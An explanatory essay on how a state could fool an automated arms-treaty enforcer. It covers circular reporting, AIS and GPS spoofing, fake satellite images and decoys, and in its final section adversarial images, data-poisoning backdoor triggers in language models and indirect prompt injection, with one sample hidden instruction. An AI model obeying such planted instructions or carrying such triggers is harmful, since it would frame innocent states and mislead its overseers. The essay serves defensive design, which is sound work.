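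Curveball's story appeared in almost 100 American intelligence reports, and Bush used it in at least four speeches and statements before the war. Other leaders then repeated it. A program that counted documents could have treated one man's invention as overwhelming evidence. Analysts call it circular reporting when a claim seems to have several sources because people repeat it without making clear where it came from.

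Suppose the odds that state B has a secret weapons laboratory are 1 to 1,000, and a report of one is five times as likely if the laboratory exists as if it doesn't. Five independent reports would raise the odds to about 3 to 1 in favour, a probability of 76%. Five copies of the same report should raise them only to 1 to 200, or about 0.5%. Software that treated the copies as independent would put the probability at 76% instead.

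Software can easily recognise exact copies, but it may miss a claim that has been translated or rewritten. *Evidence Poisoning* (2026), by the open-source investigator Nico Dekens, describes how a claim can be rewritten as it spreads online. Someone posts it, a poor-quality website turns it into an article, and other websites rewrite the article. An AI tool then summarises them as "several online sources". People can start this process deliberately so that investigators later find the claim wherever they look. Dekens's cases are hypothetical, so they show how the deception works but not how often it succeeds.

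Studies of how often chatbots repeat planted falsehoods have produced very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of its tests. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that four chatbots did so in only 5% of answers. The chatbots mostly cited the network when few other sources covered the question. Both studies tested older models, but this pattern is worrying for treaty enforcement because reliable sources are least likely to cover a remote laboratory or an obscure shipment. If an automated enforcer searched the web for evidence, an attacker could mislead it with planted pages, without poisoning its training data.

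Secrecy creates a similar problem between governments. British ministers publicly supported the yellow rain charge in 1982, when Britain's own laboratory at Porton Down was already testing samples for trichothecenes. The laboratory found none in about 70 samples over the next two years, but Britain did not publish this until 1986, according to Meselson and Robinson. An enforcer that counted British support as independent confirmation would have relied on a political statement that the laboratory could not confirm.

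An enforcer needs to trace each report to the person or instrument that first observed the event, so that it does not count copies as separate evidence, and treat reports it cannot trace as if they shared one origin. That rule would have reduced Curveball's 100 reports to one. It would also undercount genuine witnesses who have to stay anonymous, which would help governments that threaten people who speak out.

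### When a violator says the evidence is fake

States that have broken treaties also call the evidence against them fake, so an enforcer that discounted all evidence that the accused state disputes would miss some real violations.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Its government later said that rebels had staged attacks that others blamed on Syrian forces. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, created a team to identify who was responsible. al-bab's *Fakes and Fantasies*, a critical account of the Syrian denials, describes how investigators tested several ways in which rebels might have faked the evidence:

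| Possible deception | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Rebels blew up an empty chemical bomb at Ltamenah | The fuse had worked normally on impact and showed no damage from an outside explosion |
| Rebels took bomb fragments from an old test range to Ltamenah | None of the aerial weapons tested at the range had contained sarin, but the fragments at Ltamenah had traces of it |
| Someone dropped gas cylinders from a 200-metre radio mast near Saraqeb | Images showed craters from explosions near the mast, but none of the kind a falling cylinder would make |

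The chemistry was stronger evidence than the absence of signs of staging. Samples from Ltamenah, where bombs released sarin on 24 and 30 March 2017, contained a combination of chemicals consistent with Syria's stockpile and production method. The investigators knew of nobody else who made sarin that way. To fake the attacks, rebels would have needed sarin that matched the government's and the right bomb parts, and Syria insisted that it had not lost any of the bombs.

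The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out both sarin attacks. It also blamed Syrian forces for a chlorine attack at Douma in April 2018. People who thought the Douma attack was staged had cited a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW employee, who thought that someone had more likely placed the two gas cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air. The team considered this possibility but concluded in January 2023 that a helicopter had dropped them.

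The same government can make both false accusations and false denials. The US National Defense University's *Russian Information Manipulation About Chemical Weapons* argues that Russia has denied its own use of chemical weapons while accusing Ukraine of violations without concrete evidence, perhaps to prepare for a staged attack. This is an American government institution's view of a rival, but an enforcer would face the same difficulty with any state that lies both as accuser and as accused.

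A denial alone is almost no evidence either way, because innocent and guilty states both deny accusations. If the enforcer threw out every case that the accused disputed, it would catch no violators once they learned the rule. Ignoring denials would be no better, because the enforcer would have punished Laos and Vietnam when the supposed evidence against them was bee droppings.

The enforcer should instead ask whether an innocent explanation makes testable predictions. The bee explanation predicted hollow pollen from local plants, and investigators found it. The radio-mast explanation predicted a type of crater that investigators did not find. American officials added pollen to their toxin theory only after others had discovered it, so the pollen did not support the theory.

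These checks required new observations, which included looking through a microscope, watching bees in Thailand and comparing sarin samples. Software with only the accuser's evidence could not have made them. An accused state can also prevent the checks that might clear it. Laos and Vietnam barred UN investigators from the alleged attack sites, so the investigators relied on interviews and could neither prove nor dismiss the yellow rain charge. An enforcer that treated this refusal as proof of guilt would probably have punished both countries for attacks that never happened.

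## Faking a violation in front of the sensors

An attacker can use forged papers and invented stories to deceive whoever reads them, but can also spoof the sensors. Spoofing means deliberately producing false sensor data or staging a false scene in front of a sensor. State C could add false readings to the seismic data, or it could set off ordinary explosives underground, which the seismometers would record accurately.

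Averaging readings from more sensors reduces random error because the individual errors partly cancel out. If a ship carries 100 navigation receivers, each wrong by about 10 metres in a random direction, their average position is wrong by only about 1 metre. But if C broadcasts a false signal that shifts every receiver's reading 5 km east, the average is also 5 km too far east.

A staged event affects the enforcer's alarms in the same way. In the earlier example, three independent tests for nuclear explosions raised the share of alarms that were real to about 99%. Suppose C now stages one event a decade that passes all three. Each decade, the enforcer would raise 0.73 correct alarms, 0.01 accidental false alarms and 1 staged one, so only 42% of its alarms would be real. Even if the tests caught every real explosion and never produced an accidental false alarm, only 50% would be real. To do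 better, the enforcer needs evidence that C did not think of faking or could not fake.

### Hiding a violation and inventing one

Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, distinguished hiding what is real from showing what is false. States that break treaties mostly want to hide what they are doing, and treaty negotiators have tried to stop them. In 1985 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote that parties usually promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites and similar instruments, or deliberately conceal things from them. That promise might forbid a party from feeding false signals to its rival's satellites, but it does not bind C, which never joined the treaty.

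Many hiding techniques, such as camouflage nets and jamming (drowning a signal in noise), are useless for framing another state because they remove evidence. However, if the enforcer treated missing data as a sign of guilt, C could frame B just by jamming a sensor near B.

A state that hides a weapons programme must suppress every trace of it for years, whereas someone who fakes a violation by another state only has to supply the evidence the enforcer requires and sustain the deception until the penalty. But the accused state controls its own territory, so the forger will find it hard to build anything there. Data or signals will usually be easier to fake than objects, except in places such as the open sea, which the forger can reach as easily as the accused state can.

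The table gives a rough comparison of what C would need:

| Evidence | What a convincing fake needs | Difficulty for C | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship position reports | A plausible track and access to a data feed | Low | A satellite image taken at the same moment |
| Satellite navigation | A transmitter near the target | Moderate | The ship's own radar, or satellite images |
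| Satellite images | A generated picture and a believable source | Very low | Another satellite's picture of the same place |
| Objects on the ground | A copy with the right shape, heat and radar reflection | High on B's land | A visit by an inspector |
| Seismic records | A large explosion, or matching false data from many stations | High | An inspection of the site |
| Air samples | Fresh radioactive gas and the right wind | High | No seismic event, or clean samples elsewhere |
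| Data-centre monitoring | A stolen cryptographic key or false meter readings | Unknown | A physical count of the chips |

### Warships that were somewhere else

Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through a collision-avoidance system called AIS. Coastal receivers and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and websites combine them into maps. In 2020 and 2021, someone used this system to make warships appear in places they had not visited.

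Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how the analyst Bjorn Bergman found false tracks of naval vessels. Maps had shown nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. Bergman found an unusual pattern in the technical details of the messages reporting those positions and searched a global database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, almost all from the United States and Europe, had tracks with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

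He then compared the tracks with radar and optical images from European satellites, and confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries. Whenever an image coincided with a suspect track, it showed no ship there. When the same vessels sent normal broadcasts, the images showed them in the right place. On 17 September 2020, for example, the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships seemed to be sailing about 20 miles off Ireland, but a satellite image from that day showed none of them.

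Some of the tracks would have supported serious accusations if anyone had believed them. Confirmed and suspected fakes showed 11 warships from NATO and allied countries entering Russian territorial waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. One track placed the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad on 26 November 2020. The supposed visit was so short that no satellite image was available to check it. The radar satellites photograph a given place in Europe only about every other day, so a forger could choose a time when none was overhead.

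On 18 and 19 June 2021, position reports showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed both ships still in dock. On 23 June the Defender did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the disputed waters, and Russia said that its forces fired warning shots. An enforcer that had learned from the first incident to ignore the Defender's position reports near Crimea would have missed the real voyage.

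Bergman did not know who had made the tracks. According to the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, all the false data seemed to come from shore-based receivers. Bergman told Euronews (2021) that someone can simulate a whole track and add it to a receiver's data, without a ship or a radio. Organisers of online sailing races had already done this, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone, and their imaginary yachts had appeared among real ships on public maps.

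Bergman cleanly separated the known fakes from real tracks, but he found them through a pattern the forger left in the messages. A more careful forger would remove that pattern, so his search cannot show how many other false tracks there were.

### False navigation signals

Someone can also make a real ship report the wrong position. Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and civilian ones usually carry no proof of where they came from. A nearby transmitter can therefore override them with stronger fake signals. The ship's receiver then calculates a false position, which the ship's AIS equipment broadcasts.

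Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for such signals in reports from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. Their software flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and positions more than 5 km from where a ship should have been, given its earlier movement. It counted an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour looked impossible. The researchers then looked for places where many ships had such episodes at once, because a transmitter affects every ship in range, while a broken transponder affects only one.

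The study found 31 persistent hotspots of interference, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea near Sudan, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after receiving false signals and was stuck for more than five weeks. The study's data show the same interference there five months before the grounding.

The method works well for finding interference across a whole region, but it would be less useful for finding an attempt to frame one state. It excludes anomalies that affect a single ship. It also allows errors of up to 5 km (2.7 nautical miles), which is further than the Defender went into the disputed waters. A smaller tolerance would catch subtler fakes, but Raymaker and colleagues chose 5 km partly because ordinary GPS and timing errors would cause false alarms at a lower setting.

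A false navigation signal can also incriminate a ship by accident. The hotspots for these signals coincide with regional conflicts and sanctions, and some of the people transmitting there may only want to confuse drones. If their signal moves a fishing boat's reported position into a closed military zone, an automated enforcer could penalise the country whose flag the boat flies.

Aviation figures suggest that this kind of interference is common and growing. Reports of GPS spoofing were 193% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of jamming were 67% higher, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. In July, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned that both were becoming more severe and sophisticated. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which also quotes an estimate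 that the true number is 50 times higher.

Slides from ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation organisation, support this. In one set of monitoring data for the six months to May 2026, pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of the interference that instruments detected, which would mean one report for every 12 to 38 incidents. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) cites a report by six countries which found that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in Europe.

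Spoofing can also affect an aircraft's position reports after the false signals stop. ICAO's slides describe 397 transatlantic flights that received false signals over the Black Sea. About 10% of them were still broadcasting the lowest possible reliability rating for their position when they reached the ocean. An enforcer should check that rating, because it is a warning from the aircraft's own equipment that the position may be wrong.

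People may agree that interference took place but disagree about who caused it. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that after GPS jamming over Stockholm in November 2026, a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, while another analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. Both could be right, but an enforcer would have to know whose ship it was.

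### Generated satellite images

Fake satellite images predate generative AI. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports that Russia faked satellite images of the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. AI has made such fakes much easier to produce, and they spread widely during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

The *Tehran Times*, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, posted two images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone strike. DW found that the images showed an American naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth picture from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles. According to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, the "after" image had extra buildings and contained Google's hidden watermark for AI-generated content.

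But Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed the damage. An enforcer that took the fake as proof that nothing had happened there would have missed the attack.

Forgers also faked the source of some images. Someone set up a social media account in the name of MizarVision, a satellite-intelligence company in Shanghai, and used its logo on pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. The smoke plumes looked almost identical, and the company said it had no account on that website.

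On 30 July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let users alter satellite images by typing what they wanted to see. Matt Korda used it to make a fake Russian missile silo, which he showed next to a real one in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). He warned that a fake missile base would take about a minute to make. Google said that anyone could check for its watermark, but Korda reports that researchers quickly showed this was not reliable. Even a reliable watermark would only help against forgers who use a tool that adds one. Google withdrew the tool the day after adding it, as Brumfiel also reported in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

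Software that looks for signs of AI generation works much less well on unfamiliar images. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, trained five detectors on real images from several collections and fakes from several AI image generators. They then tested them on fakes from new generators, and finally on a mixture of those fakes and real images from new sources:

| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and new sources |
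|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

In the hardest test, the best detector recognised 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real images. Passing this detector raises the odds that an image is genuine only 3.3-fold. Flagged images also need checking, because if 1 in 1,000 of the images that reach the enforcer is fake, about 99% of those flagged will be genuine.

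A detector's performance also depends on the images used to train it. Arndt and colleagues trained detectors on two older collections, FSI and DM-AER. On images from other collections, these detectors averaged 60% and 64%, where guessing would score 50%. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) drew its roughly 134,000 images from those two collections, so its results may be a poor guide to newer fakes. A forger could fool detectors more often than any of these tests suggest, by trying many images against a detector or altering one to fool it.

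An enforcer can avoid much of this problem by accepting images only from satellites whose data it can authenticate, and by ordering a second picture of any suspected violation. This is harder during a war. DW reports that many commercial satellite companies restricted access to high-resolution images of the Iran conflict to prevent their use in targeting, which left fewer genuine pictures to compare with the fakes.

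### Decoys and staged events

A second satellite will not expose a fake if there is a physical decoy on the ground. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukrainian decoys, wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Other decoys are inflatable, and manufacturers add heat sources and radar reflectors to fool thermal and radar sensors as well as cameras.

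Ukraine put its decoys on land it controlled, which C could not easily do in B. But B's own decoys could cause a false alarm. Suppose a treaty allows A and B 50 rocket launchers each, and B has 50 real ones and builds 20 wooden ones to protect them from attack. Software that counts launchers from above would find 70 and report a violation. B could prove its innocence by revealing which launchers were wooden, but if A learned this too, the decoys would no longer protect the real ones.

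A fake nuclear test is much harder to arrange. If C added false data to one seismic station, the enforcer could check whether the other stations had recorded the same event, as some newer classifiers already do. A real explosion would pass this check because every station in range would record it. In 1993, American scientists set off more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada, and the seismic signals closely resembled those of nearby nuclear tests. C would struggle to set off such an explosion secretly inside B. It could more easily use the seabed near B's coast, or its own side of a shared border if the enforcer's location estimates were poor.

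A chemical explosion releases no radioactive xenon, but a lack of xenon would not fully clear B, because a well-sealed nuclear test can also keep its gas underground. An inspection of the site would be more convincing, since a nuclear explosion leaves radioactive debris in the rock and a chemical one does not. But if the explosion was on C's side of the border, C could refuse to allow an inspection.

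To fake the gas as well, C would need a fresh supply from a reactor or medical isotope plant, and a wind that made the gas seem to come from B. The supply would have to be fresh because xenon-133, one of the main isotopes that test-ban monitors look for, has a half-life of about five days. Surface samples are easier to contaminate, as happened by accident in Iran with imported centrifuge parts.

A treaty on AI would depend on newer instruments, which nobody has tested against a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to monitor large data centres. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence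 agencies.

Most of this work is about states that fake compliance. Inspectors might, for example, re-run part of a declared computing job to check that a data centre did what its owner claimed. A state might design code and data to pass such a check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting them as an unsolved problem.

Some of the same weaknesses could help someone fake a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that report their own location. Servers around the world would send each chip a message and measure how quickly it replied, which limits how far away it can be. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. If C obtained the key of one of B's chips, it could answer from somewhere else and make B appear to have an undeclared data centre.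 Inspectors could then check whether the real chip was still in its rack. Baker and colleagues also suggest that if a monitoring device can enforce the rules, for example by disabling chips, several parties should have to approve any penalty.

### Signed data and what a signature proves

Arms control researchers were working on the problem of forged sensor data decades before generative AI. Suppose one country installs a seismometer in a borehole on another's territory. The monitoring country worries that the host will alter the readings, while the host worries that the instrument will secretly send out other information, such as details of a nearby military base.

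If the instrument encrypted everything, A could trust the readings but B could not see what was leaving the country. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, looked for a way to prove that data were authentic without making them secret. In one such method, the instrument sends its readings in plain form and adds a digital signature, a number calculated from the readings and a private key sealed inside the instrument. B receives a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. The exchange then works as follows:

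1. The instrument records the ground motion, adds the time and signs the result.
2. B reads the message and checks that it contains only what the treaty allows.
3. B uses the public key to check the signature. If the method permits only one valid signature for each message, the instrument cannot hide extra information in it.
4. B releases the message to A, which checks the signature again. If B has changed even one reading, the check fails.

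The signed time also prevents B from sending an old, quiet recording in place of a new one. But A built the instrument and might have kept a copy of the private key. A could then forge a record of a nuclear test and accuse B, or B could dismiss a genuine record by claiming that A had forged it. An outside judge could not tell who was lying.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) solved this by linking two or more authentication systems, each from a different party. A, B and a neutral organisation could each supply a device that signs the readings in turn. Each party needs to trust only its own device. A forgery would go undetected only if all the parties cooperated, and no party has to keep any of the data secret from the others. An automated enforcer that required all three signatures would reject a record forged by C, even if C had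 stolen A's key.

The paper presents this as a complete technical solution to the problem of trustworthy treaty verification, but it assumes that a deceiver can only forge, alter or resend data. If C sets off chemical explosives near B, the seismometer will measure the shaking correctly and all three devices will sign the reading. The signatures prove which instrument the data came from and that nobody has changed the data since, but not that the explosion was nuclear or that B caused it.

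The shipping cases show what signing data can and can't prevent. If every ship signed its position reports, the forger of the warship tracks would have needed the navies' private keys. But the MSC Antonia would have signed its false positions, because its own receiver had calculated them from counterfeit signals. To prevent this, designers would have to authenticate the navigation signals too. Similarly, a satellite that signed its photographs would stop someone from passing off an AI-generated image of a missile silo as one of them, but it would also sign a genuine photograph of a wooden decoy of a rocket launcher.

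A valid signature could make a staged event harder for B to dispute, because B could no longer argue that someone had altered the data. Signing is still worthwhile because C could no longer frame B just by forging data on a laptop. C would have to send people and equipment, which costs more and leaves physical evidence for inspectors to find.

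## Attacks on the AI that reads the sensor data

An attacker who cannot stage a convincing scene can target the AI that interprets the evidence. State C might slightly alter a satellite photograph of a housing estate so that people still see houses but the enforcer's software reports something else. State C might also plant misleading material in the software's training data, or hide instructions in a document that the software will read.

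### How a small change can alter the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Let f be a classifier, x an image that it labels correctly, and t the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker adds a change δ, which raises or lowers each colour value in the image. The result is a targeted adversarial example if:

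f(x + δ) = t, and no colour value changes by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the change hard to notice. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) set it at 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so no value moved by more than about 6% of the full range.

Trained models are vulnerable to such examples partly because they add up a huge number of small clues. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each value by a weight of the same size and adds the results to get a suspicion score. Random changes to the image mostly cancel out, so their typical effect on the score grows only with the square root of the number of values. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the score in the same direction, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of values. For this image, the attacker's changes move the score about 388 times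 as far as random changes of the same size.

Real models are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in roughly this way. Training also rewards a model only for its answers on the examples it receives, so its answers on unusual images close to those examples are largely unconstrained. A classifier can therefore have a very low false positive rate on ordinary photographs and still misclassify most of the photographs an attacker prepares.

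### Hiding an object and inventing one

*NaturalAE* (2020) distinguishes a hiding attack, which stops a detector from recognising an object, from an appearing attack, which makes it report an object that is not there. A successful hiding attack produces a false negative. C needs an appearing attack to frame B.

Researchers who work with overhead images have mostly studied how to hide objects. The earliest experiments on satellite image classifiers, in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), used computer simulations of physical attacks. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues tested attacks outdoors. They trained a standard detector to find cars from above and designed patterns that lowered its confidence. They then put printed copies on car roofs, or on the ground around the cars, and took pictures from a tenth floor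 about 40 m up and from a drone at 60 m.

The table shows how far the detector's average confidence in the cars fell. The random patterns show how much of the effect came just from covering part of the scene:

| Pattern | Random pattern, on a computer | Designed pattern, on a computer | Designed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof, side street | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| On the ground, side street | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
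| On the roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

Printed patterns worked, but their effect varied widely. In the car park, the same kind of roof pattern cut the detector's confidence by 79% for a blue car but only 25% for a white one. The ground pattern did better than the roof pattern in computer tests but worse outdoors.

Simulated snow, rain and fog weakened the designed patterns only moderately, for example cutting the reduction for the roof pattern in the side street from 71% to about 62%. Bad weather also harms the detector itself. Similar computer tests in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found that simulated weather alone lowered a standard accuracy score from 56% to 34%. A roof pattern lowered it to 7%. The paper's outdoor figures come from the 2021 experiment, so they do not confirm it independently.

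Distance is a bigger obstacle, because the roof pattern was about 1.2 m long and would span only about four pixels in a sharp commercial satellite image, where each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground. Du and colleagues also knew everything about the detector they attacked, and they note that earlier patterns designed for one type of detector often worked poorly against another.

Other hiding attacks target different parts of the system. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes patterns that hide aircraft. *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) describes painted panels that bias a satellite's cloud detector toward reporting clouds but blend into the ground in visible light. If the satellite discards images it labels as cloudy, analysts on the ground will not see what was next to the panel.

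There is less evidence about attacks that make software report nonexistent objects. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack on software that finds objects in radar images. In some cases, the software reported numerous objects that did not exist. These reports are false alarms, but C would need more control to frame B, because C would have to make the software report something that the treaty forbids.

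Fu and colleagues achieved more of that control. They took 500 pairs of overhead images showing different kinds of land, and altered one image in each pair so that AI models would describe it as the other. They designed the changes using five openly available image encoders, which are programs that turn a picture into numbers, without access to the internals of the models they were attacking. Before the changes, none of the models' descriptions matched the wrong image. Afterwards, 50% of GPT-5-mini's descriptions did when the altered images came from one of two collections, and 71% did when they came from the other. The best earlier method had reached 30% and 39%. Descriptions from GeoChat and TeoChat, two models built for overhead images, matched the wrong image 71% to 75% of the time, so specialised training had not protected them. In one case, models shown an altered picture of a residential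 area described car parks and cars.

In these figures, an attack counted as a success if another AI model scored the two descriptions as more than 0.5 similar, which is a loose standard for a legal finding. Several of the target models, including LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat, use an image encoder from the same family as the researchers' five encoders, so they were more familiar than the phrase "unknown model" suggests. The images also showed ordinary types of land instead of weapons.

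The most important limit is that Fu and colleagues edited image files. To do the same, C would have to change a photograph after the satellite took it and before the enforcer read it, and a signature made inside the satellite would expose the edit. None of these studies placed an object on the ground that made a model report a chosen weapon in an overhead image. If C could edit the enforcer's images, it could probably frame B, but there is little evidence yet that it could do so with paint or printed patterns.

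### Triggers planted in the training data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later makes errors the attacker wants. A poisoned model may behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. C might plant a trigger years in advance, then use it in a report about B.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of every size they tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The attack failed when they used 100 documents.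 Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

The researchers also fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

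The 250-document result is less alarming for an enforcer than it first appears, because the trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice and which nobody would treat as grounds for sanctions. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a trigger that made a model misjudge one state's laboratories in fluent, plausible prose might need many more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not give their models the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger.

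Later work disagrees about how well triggers survive that later training:

- *Clean training removed the trigger.* The researchers behind *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a trigger by poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger worked over 90% of the time. Clean training on human preferences then deactivated it.
- *Clean training removed most of the effect.* *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a subtler attack, in which posts in public discussions made models favour one named thing over another. Later training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models about 10 to 20 times larger.
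- *The trigger survived.* In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters still obeyed a trigger after clean training. Without the trigger, they produced the harmful output in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary tests were within a point of an unpoisoned model's.

The attack that survived shows that good test results cannot rule out a hidden trigger, because a tester who never types the trigger phrase will find nothing wrong. It is not evidence that 250 documents could corrupt a finished enforcement model, since the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, roughly 600 times the share that Souly and colleagues needed for their largest model.

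An enforcer's designers can choose its training data, which limits what C can do by posting text online. They have less protection against the treaty's own members. If A supplied the recordings of B's mine blasts used to train a seismic classifier, A could label some of them as nuclear tests. The designers would need to record who supplied each example and compare it with recordings from other sources.

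### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text, and it sometimes mistakes one for the other. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into a document, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. For instance, a trade report about B might contain an instruction for any AI reading it to record B's vaccine plant as a confirmed weapons site.

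For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest with 41 scenarios. In each, an AI agent carried out an ordinary task, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and the contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. To succeed in most scenarios, the contestant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

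Every model tested was vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant on average, and the link between capability and resistance was too weak to distinguish from chance.

A rate per attempt is hard to translate into the risk for one enforcer because it includes clumsy first tries and because success depended heavily on the task. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and never in the other 24. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for this kind of one-step attack, because contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less, but a government could spend months on one document and would need it to work only once.

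The tested models date from 2025, and some successors are harder to attack. When the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

Designers can also limit what a hidden instruction can do. Dziemian and colleagues recommend separating untrusted text from the part of a system that decides what to do. In an enforcer, one model might read documents and only fill in a form with dates, quantities and names. A separate program that never receives the documents would apply the treaty's rules to the form. An instruction hidden in the trade report could still cause a false entry in the form, but an order to impose a penalty or ignore B's reply would not reach the program.

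### How well defences hold up

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which can make it look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks for each of 12 published defences of language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

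Two of the defences tried to keep the model following the user's request, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Filters that screen text for suspicious instructions did only slightly better, and the most resistant one still let through 71% of the adapted attacks. The researchers observed that filters could not catch the subtler attacks without flagging much more harmless text. An enforcer that used a stricter filter would therefore reject more genuine documents, including some that an accused state sends in its own defence.

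These attackers had large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, could see the filter's confidence score after every try. C would probably have neither the score nor unlimited tries. But the researchers also ran a contest with over 500 people, who often had only limited feedback. On a selection of the tasks, the contestants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

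**Adversarial training** means adding attacked examples to the training data with the correct answers. It helps if engineers keep generating new attacks against the model as it learns. Nasr and colleagues say that only this form has made image models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Training on a fixed set of attacks fails much as testing on one does, because attackers can adapt. Against one language model trained this way, 2% of standard attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adapted ones.

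**Certified robustness** uses a proof, rather than testing, to show that small changes to an image cannot alter the AI's label. Suppose the winning label beats the runner-up by a margin m, and engineers can prove that changing the image by a distance d never changes the margin by more than L × d. Then no change smaller than m ÷ L can alter the label. With a margin of 0.6 and L equal to 2, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the label, whatever attack method produces it, known or unknown.

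The enforcer could protect an innocent state by refusing to act on any image without a certified label. If an image has a certified label of "missile base", the model gives the same label to every image within the certified distance. An attacker therefore cannot have produced that label by making a change within that distance to a photograph that the model would otherwise have read correctly.

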